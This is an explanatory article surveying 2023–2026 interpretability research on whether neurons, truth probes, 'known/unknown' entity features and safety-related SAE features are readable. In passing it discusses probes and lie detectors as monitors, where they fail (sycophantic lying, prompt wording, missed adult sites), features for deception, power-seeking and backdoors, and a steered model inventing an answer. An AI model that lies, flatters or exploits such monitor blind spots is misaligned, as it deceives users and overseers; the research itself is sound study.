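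The 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. The 90 percent figure comes from a newer model about twenty times as large, was obtained with better tools, and counts poles instead of neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 90 percent of poles would correspond to 81 percent of neurons with one main job on each side. The standards for success also differ, since the OpenAI scores measured how well a description predicts activations, while Cammarata's figure depends on a judgement about what belongs together.

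Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the choice of cutoff. One neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic, but more weakly on text about other subjects, including other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also assigned this neuron seemingly unrelated functions, but these were often cases where the next word was "boat". The tool did not detect this pattern because it analyzed only the preceding text.

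Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more inputs in small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic. Knowing the history makes the mixture seem less arbitrary and may help predict what else the neuron responds to. But anyone using the neuron as a detector still has to tell its different triggers apart.

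*NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that a neuron can mix several meanings, and separates its activations by meaning before describing them. In three smaller models, including Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions predicted activations better than those from methods that describe a neuron in a single pass. This result fits either view, since the meanings could be variants of one idea or unrelated concepts.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

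*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. When the team kept the strongest 7.8 percent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

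If the loss were initially 2, this would raise the perplexity by about 6 percent. The SAE reconstruction that Cunningham and colleagues tested in Pythia-70M increased the loss by about 15 percent, even though it replaced the stream at only one layer. The comparison is rough, since that SAE was an early one for a tiny model, but it shows one advantage of neurons, which can be studied without training a second network that may leave out something the model uses.

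Sparse activations may not be interpretable, so Tigges and colleagues also examined what strong activations do. They traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The neuron for titles passed a similar test. Because random text rarely contains closely related concepts, the result shows that a description is roughly right but doesn't show that it is precise.

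Two further tests were harder. In the first, the judge used the description to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired some of the damage from removing the neuron, 73 percent of the most that such a replacement could repair. In the second, text written from a description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. An incorrect description would be unlikely to produce such text, but one that captured only one of a neuron's triggers might.

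The results could also depend on the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes the useful standard that an explanation should predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The choice of texts matters for safety because problems often appear in unusual inputs, and an ordinary sample is most likely to miss a neuron's rare triggers.

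### A neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely when the model has to name the password-cracking tool "John the Ripper", and also when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

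To find out what a neuron adds, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced that July. Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens includes an estimate of what later layers do to a direction. Elie's *J-space, open models* describes the calculation as nudging the residual stream at one layer and recording how the final layer moves in response. The average response over many texts and positions is a matrix J, and the scores for all tokens are

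scores = U J v

where v is the direction of interest and U the output matrix. For the logit lens, the scores are just U v.

For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, a neuron adds v = (1, 0), and the score for "John" is the second coordinate of the final vector. The logit lens gives "John" a score of 0. But if raising the first coordinate by 1 in this layer raises the last layer's first coordinate by 1 and its second by 0.5 on average, then Jv = (1, 0.5) and "John" scores 0.5.

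The sign also matters for a gated neuron. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w, and −w is the direction to read. Reading w would show the tokens that the neuron makes less likely.

The J-lens uses the same average matrix for every text, although a later layer may respond differently to a small change in a recipe than in a legal contract. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add that some positions contribute very noisy measurements. They improved the lens by grouping similar activations, estimating a matrix for each group, and giving low-quality groups little weight.

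In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is a share of cases, so more than 1 percent of neurons may respond to several concepts. For example, the "John" neuron responds to questions about both software and the Bible, yet by this measure it adds just one thing. This way of counting is right for explaining a prediction but may not be right for monitoring, since a high activation alone would not show which subject the model is processing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

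Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning without being necessary, as with Munigety's name features.

### Circuits made of neurons

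If neurons are good units of analysis, a small set of them should explain a behaviour. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to preserve half of the model's preference for the correct verb form in a subject-verb agreement task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task on Llama 3.1 8B and needed only about 200 neurons to preserve almost all of the preference.

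They measured how well a set of neurons, C, preserves the behaviour by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. For m(M) the whole model runs normally, for m(C) everything outside the set is fixed at its average value, and for m(∅) every unit is. If the whole model has a difference of 4, the set alone has 3.8 and the fully averaged model has 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. The team also did the reverse and fixed only the neurons in the set, which should destroy the preference if the set is complete.

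Two changes account for most of the improvement. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, before the MLP's last matrix multiplication, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's importance with a method that treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for a given text. With both changes, neurons matched SAE features. Additional results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported this. Neurons may therefore have done poorly in some earlier studies partly because of where researchers measured them.

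A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features closely follow one neuron each. Neurons are therefore a strong baseline for learned dictionaries. The other transcoder features varied between training runs, but they represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did.

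### A smaller share but a larger number

The figure of 7.8 percent comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, need for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9 percent. The share fell as models grew in all four families of dense models (ones without separate experts), for example from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent in Google's Gemma 3 family.

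The largest Gemma 3 model still needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has 36 times as many neurons in total and needs a little over half as large a share of them.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
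| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are far larger than the 200 neurons for verb agreement because they cover everything that affects the next token. The 200-neuron circuit covers only the choice between two forms of a verb, and the other neurons still contribute their average values.

inneratom-ai also found that the percentage for the Goodfire model depends on what one counts. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that is always active, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If one includes it, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent, which is still much sparser than any Gemma 3 model.

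The router may account for some of the clarity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. It is unknown whether this applies to the Goodfire model, because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

### What this means for small models

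The strongest claims about clear neurons come from models with more than 30 billion parameters. None of these studies labelled the neurons of a model like Pythia-70M with the tools of 2026, so the 90 percent figure should not be applied to it. Sparsity evidence suggests that neurons are more crowded in small models, since the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 38 percent of its neurons on each token. Small models are also usually dense, so they have no router to direct tokens to different experts.

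Neurons in a small model might represent broader concepts than those in a large one, or they might combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a single neuron in a smaller network might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network has a neuron for each. If language models behave the same way, a small one might have a neuron for code in general but none for Go. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat the neurons of a one-layer transformer as polysemantic, and the neuron for "prime factors" and "International Coven" is hard to describe as representing one broad concept.

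Both accounts could be true, but in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues found mixed neurons for phrases mostly in early layers and clear neurons for context mostly in middle layers, and Pythia-70M has only six layers. But some early neurons are readable. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) used only the weights of GPT-2 small and one sample text to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding context.

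Neurons are also easier to test in a small model. Pythia-70M has so few that researchers can ablate each in turn, and removing a single neuron can have a visible effect, as the French neuron shows. For a concept with labelled examples, the best single neuron is easy to find and requires no SAE, which makes it a natural baseline.

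## Truth, and whether the model knows the answer

A person can confirm that a neuron fires on French by reading the text. Truth is harder to check, because "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" have the same form, but only the first is true. A detector that separates such sentences might be responding to whether they are true, how likely people are to write them, or whether they agree with an answer the model has stored.

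For Paris and France, all three go together, but often they don't. A popular misconception is common in text but false. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, yet after "The city of Paris is not in" a language model may assign "France" a higher probability than any other country. A sentence that gives the correct birthplace of an obscure singer is true even if the model has nothing stored about the singer.

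### Probes from paired statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of short, uncontroversial statements. One set used the template "The city of X is in Y", with a true and a false country for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so a probe could not succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Other sets contained translations of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers.

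They recorded the residual stream at the full stop that ends each statement. This matters because a true statement and its false partner end in different words but have the same full stop. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the effect of leaving out the full stop in six small models. Without it, a detector had an average AUROC of 0.534 on the starting vectors. The AUROC should have been 0.5, since no layer had computed anything yet.

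The truth direction is the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. For new statements of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark used the corrected direction Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ describes how the activations vary among statements with the same truth value. The correction gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. For example, if the means differ by (1, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, but the second has ten times the variance of the first, the corrected direction is proportional to (1, 0.1).

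The results depended on model size. In the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The two kinds of comparison shared a direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on both kinds classified the Spanish translations with more than 95 percent accuracy in the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark concluded that linear representations of truth emerge with scale. They studied models from 2023, and later tests found clear truth directions for simple facts in much smaller models.

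They also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. In the largest model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for the city statements but −0.63 for their negations. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text did worse than chance on sets where this correlation was negative. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain why the truth probes transferred.

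The causal evidence is less clear. Marks and Tegmark asked the models to label Spanish translations as true or false, and added a direction to the activations of the false ones. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction found using statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, while the direction found using likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. Truth and likelihood almost coincide for these translations, so the experiment is a poor way to distinguish them.

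### What "not" does to a truth probe

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements without negations. Levinstein and Herrmann later added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". As they recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had seen other negated sentences in training.

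Marks and Tegmark suggest an explanation for failures of this kind. A second feature, such as a close association between "Paris" and "France", may accompany truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones. Suppose truth adds a vector t and falsehood −t, while associated names add a and unassociated names −a, with t and a perpendicular:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | t + a | −t − a |
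| Negated | t − a | −t + a |

The difference of means is 2(t + a) for plain statements and 2(t − a) for negated ones. A probe trained on plain statements therefore reads along t + a, and its score for a true negated statement is

(t + a) · (t − a) = |t|² − |a|²

If association is the stronger feature, this value is negative, and the probe ranks every false negated statement above every true one, which gives an AUROC of 0.

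Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler replied in 2024 that truth can still be read using two directions. One is a general truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements, and the other reverses under negation. In the example, adding the two differences of means gives 4t, which lies along the general truth direction, and subtracting them gives 4a, which lies along the direction that reverses.

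Vicidomini, an independent researcher, tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.954. The difference of means for plain statements had a cosine of −0.415 with the one for negated statements. In the simplified picture above, *a* would then be about 1.6 times as long as *t*.

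Whether a truth probe works on negated statements also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and became high only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 percent, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the reversing one. The two-direction picture may therefore describe a stage in the model's processing rather than its final result. This makes truth probes more promising than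 the original failure suggested, but high accuracy on plain statements does not show that a probe comes from a late enough layer.

### Why training might produce a truth signal

A language model learns to predict text, and text contains falsehoods, so it isn't obvious why the model's activations should have a direction for truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of text would then predict the next claim better.

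Their evidence from real text is weak. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label appears to cover events that an article reports as not having happened, so a meeting accurately reported as cancelled might also be labelled "certainly false".

The artificial experiment is more informative. Each training example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model that infers from the first pair which case it is in saves

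H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the last token. That is 1 bit if half the examples are true, and 0.08 bits if 99 percent are.

A one-layer transformer learned to do this by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it had stored. In a simplified version, every subject and attribute has its own perpendicular vectors of length 1. Reading "France" subtracts the vector for France and adds the one for its stored attribute, Paris. Reading an attribute does the reverse, adding the vector for the subject it belongs to and subtracting its own:

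"France, Paris": (−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0

"France, Tokyo": (−France + Paris) + (Japan − Tokyo), which has length 2

At this point, true and false pairs differ in length but not in any consistent direction. The model's rescaling step makes them differ along one direction. Suppose the rest of the activation is a vector of length 1 that is the same for every pair and perpendicular to these terms. After the model rescales the whole activation to length 1, the shared part still has length 1 for a true pair but only 1/√5, or about 0.45, for a false one, so a single threshold along the shared direction separates them. The rescaling also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without this step, true and false pairs are not linearly separable in their one-layer model.

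When every part of a one-layer model was trained with ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on natural-language facts also memorised the facts before the truth signal appeared.

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B, using sentences about the languages people speak. The model gave the right language a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference of means to one layer tended to raise the probability, even after false sentences. This suggests that the model uses the direction, at least for this kind of fact. They don't claim that Llama computes the direction as the toy model does, and they describe the toy model's mechanism as one of possibly several.

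In the toy model, "truth" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in training. If a misconception were more common in the training text than the correct claim, the model would mark the misconception as true. The toy model therefore explains how a truth direction could form, but it predicts that the direction follows whichever claim is most common in the training text.

### How far the signal reaches

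Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements that take more than one lookup to check. In all four models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on single facts about cities also worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, even a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The decline began with lists of three, perhaps because a model can check two cities without counting. In arithmetic, probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

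These failures may occur because the model represents the truth of a count in another direction, or because it doesn't compute the count reliably. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so their results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

Truth directions also depend on the wording of the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. A monitor trained on bare statements could therefore fail when a user asks the model to check them.

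Vicidomini's results suggest that truth is also harder to read when the model lacks the facts. On 45 pairs of statements about facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could reproduce, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.938. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of often obscure facts, its AUROC was 0.792. The model correctly completed only 32 percent of a sample of CounterFact prompts. When Vicidomini mixed in statements from TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, the direction's AUROC fell to 0.638, although a probe that could use every dimension still reached 0.841. Vicidomini attributes this last drop to the variety of topics, but it could also mean that the direction partly reflects what people commonly believe.

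*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes trained on one type of truth work on others, mainly in a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on any of five types worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying (false agreement with the user). The pattern was similar in Llama 8B. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a failure to transfer doesn't show that no general truth direction exists.

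All these probes classify statements that a researcher supplied. Knowing whether the model's own answer is right is often more useful to an operator. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect this on answers to the trivia question set TriviaQA, then tested them on two other sets, HaluEval and PopQA. To stop the probes from relying on cues such as answer length, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probes to predict whether that word was right, so that every kind of answer appeared equally often with each label.

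A linear probe can work on this design only if the model has already combined the answer and the word into a signal of whether they agree. Suppose instead that a correct answer simply added a vector c and a wrong one −c, while "True" added w and "False" −w. The sums would be c + w and −c − w when the word is right, and c − w and −c + w when it is wrong. Both pairs average zero, so the difference of means would also be zero. A small neural network used as a probe can combine the answer and the word itself.

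The table gives the AUROC on HaluEval and then on PopQA. On new TriviaQA questions, the small networks scored between 0.69 and 0.76.

| Model | Small network | Corrected difference of means | Plain difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.56 | 0.62, not significant |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71, 0.68 | 0.63, 0.66 | 0.60, 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.67 |

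Most of these scores are above chance but too low to flag wrong answers reliably. In five of six comparisons on the new question sets, the networks scored higher than networks trained in the usual way, which is to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the answer. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the improvement to the balanced labels, but the added word may also have prompted the model to assess its answer, and they did not test the two changes separately. They also acknowledge that a network might combine the word with a confound. If short answers are usually right, for example, it could learn that "True" after a short answer is probably correct. Linear probes are less prone to this, and they score lower except for Qwen on PopQA.

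### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B that indicate whether the model has an answer stored, rather than whether a statement is true. They asked the models about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs, for example where a player was born or who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

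For each SAE feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

score for "known" = share of known names with the feature active − share of unknown names with it active

A feature's "known" score for films is the share of known films it is active on minus the share of unknown films it is active on. A feature active on 80 percent of known films and 10 percent of unknown ones would score 0.7. The "unknown" score reverses the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. They also excluded features active on more than 2 percent of random tokens. The best remaining features came from the middle layers. In the 2B model, the "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature is active on "Michael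 Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

As a check, the team tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" feature fired on 53 percent of them in the 2B model and 55 percent in the 9B model, compared with 6 and 22 percent for the "known" feature. The "unknown" feature fired more often, as expected, but a monitor that relied on it would have missed almost half of the songs.

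Token probability would be a simpler explanation for the features, but it is an unlikely one. Unfamiliar names do contain less predictable tokens, but on ordinary web text the features' activations had a correlation of at most 0.07 with the probability of the token. The features may still track whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model can recall facts about it, because the selection method left out most familiar names about which the model can't recall any facts.

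Steering gave the clearest results. The SAEs came from the base models, but Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat versions, which further training had taught to decline some questions. They asked 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Adding the "unknown" feature made the 2B model decline almost all of them, and preventing the model from writing in that feature's direction made it decline far fewer. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. The model normally declined a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the "known" feature was added. Adding the "unknown" feature also made it decline a question about a famous player. They compared these effects with those of ten random features at the same strength. The effects were weaker in the 9B model.

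The steering vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector at those layers, and adding it did not always produce a clean refusal. When asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At a steering strength of 200, it said it had no access to such information. At 500, which is within the range used for the main results, it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player.

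Part of the mechanism involves attention heads that copy facts from a name to the end of the question. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. In the 2B model, adding the "unknown" feature lowered their attention to a known name, and adding the "known" feature raised their attention to an unknown name. In the 9B model, the top "unknown" feature had a clearly different effect from a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, but the second-best feature did in nine.

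A model may recognise a singer's name and have the singer's albums stored, but not the singer's birthplace. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also searched for features that separate right answers from wrong ones before the model gives them. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature activates on sentences about undisclosed information, such as the unknown cause of a fire. It may represent missing information in general, whether missing from a news story or from what the model has stored.

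### From a probe to a belief

Even if a probe separates true statements from false ones, the model may not believe the true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for testing whether it does. A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

The accuracy standard requires a detector to be mostly correct about facts the model would be expected to know. Truth directions in small models do well by this standard on simple facts about cities. But a detector could also meet it by tracking something other than truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any set of settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include "most Westerners believe it" and "easy to verify online". Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot separate truth from common belief.

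Requiring coherence rules out more probes. A probe that attributes to the model both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" has not found a belief, and probes from early layers fail this way. Middle-layer probes are coherent for negation and for pairs of facts, but they could still be tracking what most people believe, which may also be largely consistent.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. A direction that reverses when the subject changes counts as two methods. Evidence for small models is mixed. One direction works for several kinds of simple fact, but it fails on counting and changes with the prompt.

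A model uses a representation if it relies on that representation when it produces text. The steering result for Llama 3 8B supports such use for one kind of fact. The evidence is better for the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, since adding the feature caused refusals and removing its direction reduced them. But that feature concerns whether the model recognises a name, so these results don't show which statements the model takes to be true.

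It is therefore reasonable to say that the middle layers of a model like Llama 3 8B represent something like beliefs about simple facts, as long as we allow that "true" may turn out to mean "generally accepted". The evidence does not extend to the model's beliefs in general. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reaches a similar conclusion about current lie detectors, which need to establish what a model believes before they can classify an answer as a lie. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can score a detector's accuracy on a disputed claim such as "humans have free will", so any reading of a model's belief about it assumes that the detector works there as it does on claims about cities.

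## Harmful content

Harm is easier to check than a model's beliefs, but "harmful" can refer to the topic of a text, the purpose of a request or the consequences of an answer. A history of terrorism is about violence but may not help anyone commit it. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so an internal signal that seems to represent harm may instead represent the decision to refuse.

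### A catalogue of risky topics

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,758 features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, that respond to pornography, politics, violence or terror. A content moderator might want to watch these topics, but a text about any of them can be harmless.

Writing and scoring descriptions is expensive, so the team first needed a cheap way to choose an SAE. They collected queries on risky topics and had a language model rewrite each one to leave out the risky concept while changing as little else as possible. In one of the 10,000 pairs, "terrorist organizations" have taken over a military camp in a video game, and in the rewrite "enemy forces" have. For each feature they calculated

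freq = (pairs in which the feature fires on the original but not on the rewrite) / (all pairs)

and then counted the features with a value above 0.25. They compared six SAEs for layer 17, about halfway through the model. Each SAE had 20,480 features and kept only the k strongest for each token.

| Activations | k | Rise in the model's loss | Features with freq above 0.25 | Safety features found |
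|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.124 | 130 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.069 | 406 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.048 | 215 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.020 | 25 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.002 | 3 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 1.095 | 120 | 505 |

The SAE that reconstructed the activations best had no safety features. Weng and colleagues think this is because risky topics are rare and occupy a small part of activation space, so an SAE that uses many features per token assigns few of them to these topics. A simpler explanation may be that its features fire too often to distinguish the two versions of a pair. With k at 2,000, about a tenth of the features are active on each token. If they fired independently, a typical feature would fire at least once in 95 percent of 30-token queries, so it would nearly always fire on both versions.

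The low-compute measure ranks the six SAEs in almost the same order as the final count of safety features. Some of this agreement results from the method, because both count features that distinguish original queries from their rewrites. To qualify for a description, a feature had to fire on more than 20 percent of the original queries in some category of risk, and at least three quarters of the queries it fired on had to be originals. It therefore fired on rewrites at most a third as often as on originals, so it fired on the original alone in at least 13 percent of the pairs.

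A reasoning model then wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to predict the features' activations. The second model predicted only which of a text's eight segments would activate a feature, not the activation on every token. For example, if a feature activates on the first, third and fourth of four segments and the model predicts only the first and third, the correlation between prediction and activation is 0.58. This required 55 percent less generated text than predicting every token, and the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with scores from token-by-token predictions.

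Descriptions by DeepSeek-R1, the best of three models, scored 0.33 on average. Of these, 80 percent scored above 0.2, the threshold above which Weng and colleagues treat a feature as interpretable. That threshold is low, since predictions with a correlation of 0.2 account for only 4 percent of the variance. Many of the descriptions are probably rough guides to what a feature does.

The number of features also depends on the SAE's training data. In a preprint of *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted 2,059 features instead of 1,758, and explained that they had chosen potentially risky texts from their company's business traffic. An SAE trained on such texts may use more of its dictionary for them, so the catalogue doesn't measure how much of the model is devoted to risky topics. It is still useful for finding distinctions that Qwen makes, such as the one between sexual health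 and sexual abuse.

One experiment tested whether a feature follows the model's judgement of a text. The team asked Qwen 50 times for the main function of each of 60 websites: 20 real adult sites, 20 invented ones with similar addresses and 20 ordinary ones. One feature in layer 26 was active on the real adult sites and almost inactive on most of the others. It was moderately active on some of the invented addresses, and in those cases Qwen usually also answered confidently that they were adult sites. The feature therefore seems to follow the model's judgement even when it is wrong. Two features in layer 17 responded more to the form of the address.

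Qwen confidently classified OnlyFans as an adult site, but all three features barely activated. Other features may carry this information, or Qwen may associate the site only weakly with explicit content. Either way, a monitor built on these three features would have missed the site.

Weng and colleagues describe most of their evidence as correlational and their steering tests as preliminary. Strengthening one feature for sexual content made unsafe answers more common. But at the strongest setting, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent, fell from 49.8 to 27.9 percent, so the steering damaged much more than the model's handling of sexual content. The team did not compare it with equally strong steering along random directions.

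### Safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic. They found features for security flaws and backdoors in code, for slurs and subtler bias, for flattery, lying and the pursuit of power, and for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Changing the strength of some of these features changed the model's output in the expected way. They explicitly warned against reading too much into the mere existence of such features.

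Many of the features were abstract. They responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had learned only from text. A feature for security flaws fired both on flawed code and on general discussion of security flaws. This suggests that the feature represents a concept and not a fixed set of words, but a monitor that used it to catch a model writing insecure code would also flag ordinary discussion of computer security.

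Templeton and colleagues caution readers "not to read too much into the mere existence of such features". They point out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The same applies to weapons. A model that can summarise an encyclopedia article on anthrax must represent the subject somehow, so finding a feature for it is weak evidence about whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

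It is also hard to measure how specific such features are, because a simple calculation can identify Arabic script but not deception or danger. Templeton and colleagues instead asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well a passage matched a feature's description. They illustrated the method with features chosen for their simplicity, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

### "Safety" or "food safety"

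People looking for a safety feature often start by searching feature descriptions, which can be too broad. For example, the website Neuronpedia lists two descriptions of an SAE feature from layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B. The description generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is "safety", while the one generated by OpenAI's o4-mini says the feature detects the phrase "food safety" and closely related terms.

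If the narrower description is right, a feature that looks relevant to AI safety responds to kitchens and restaurant inspections. The feature is active on only 0.011 percent of tokens, which would fit either a narrow subject or a rare sense of a broader one. The tokens it promotes don't show which description is right. They include "heightened", "Summit" and the Korean word for "standard", all with very small weights.

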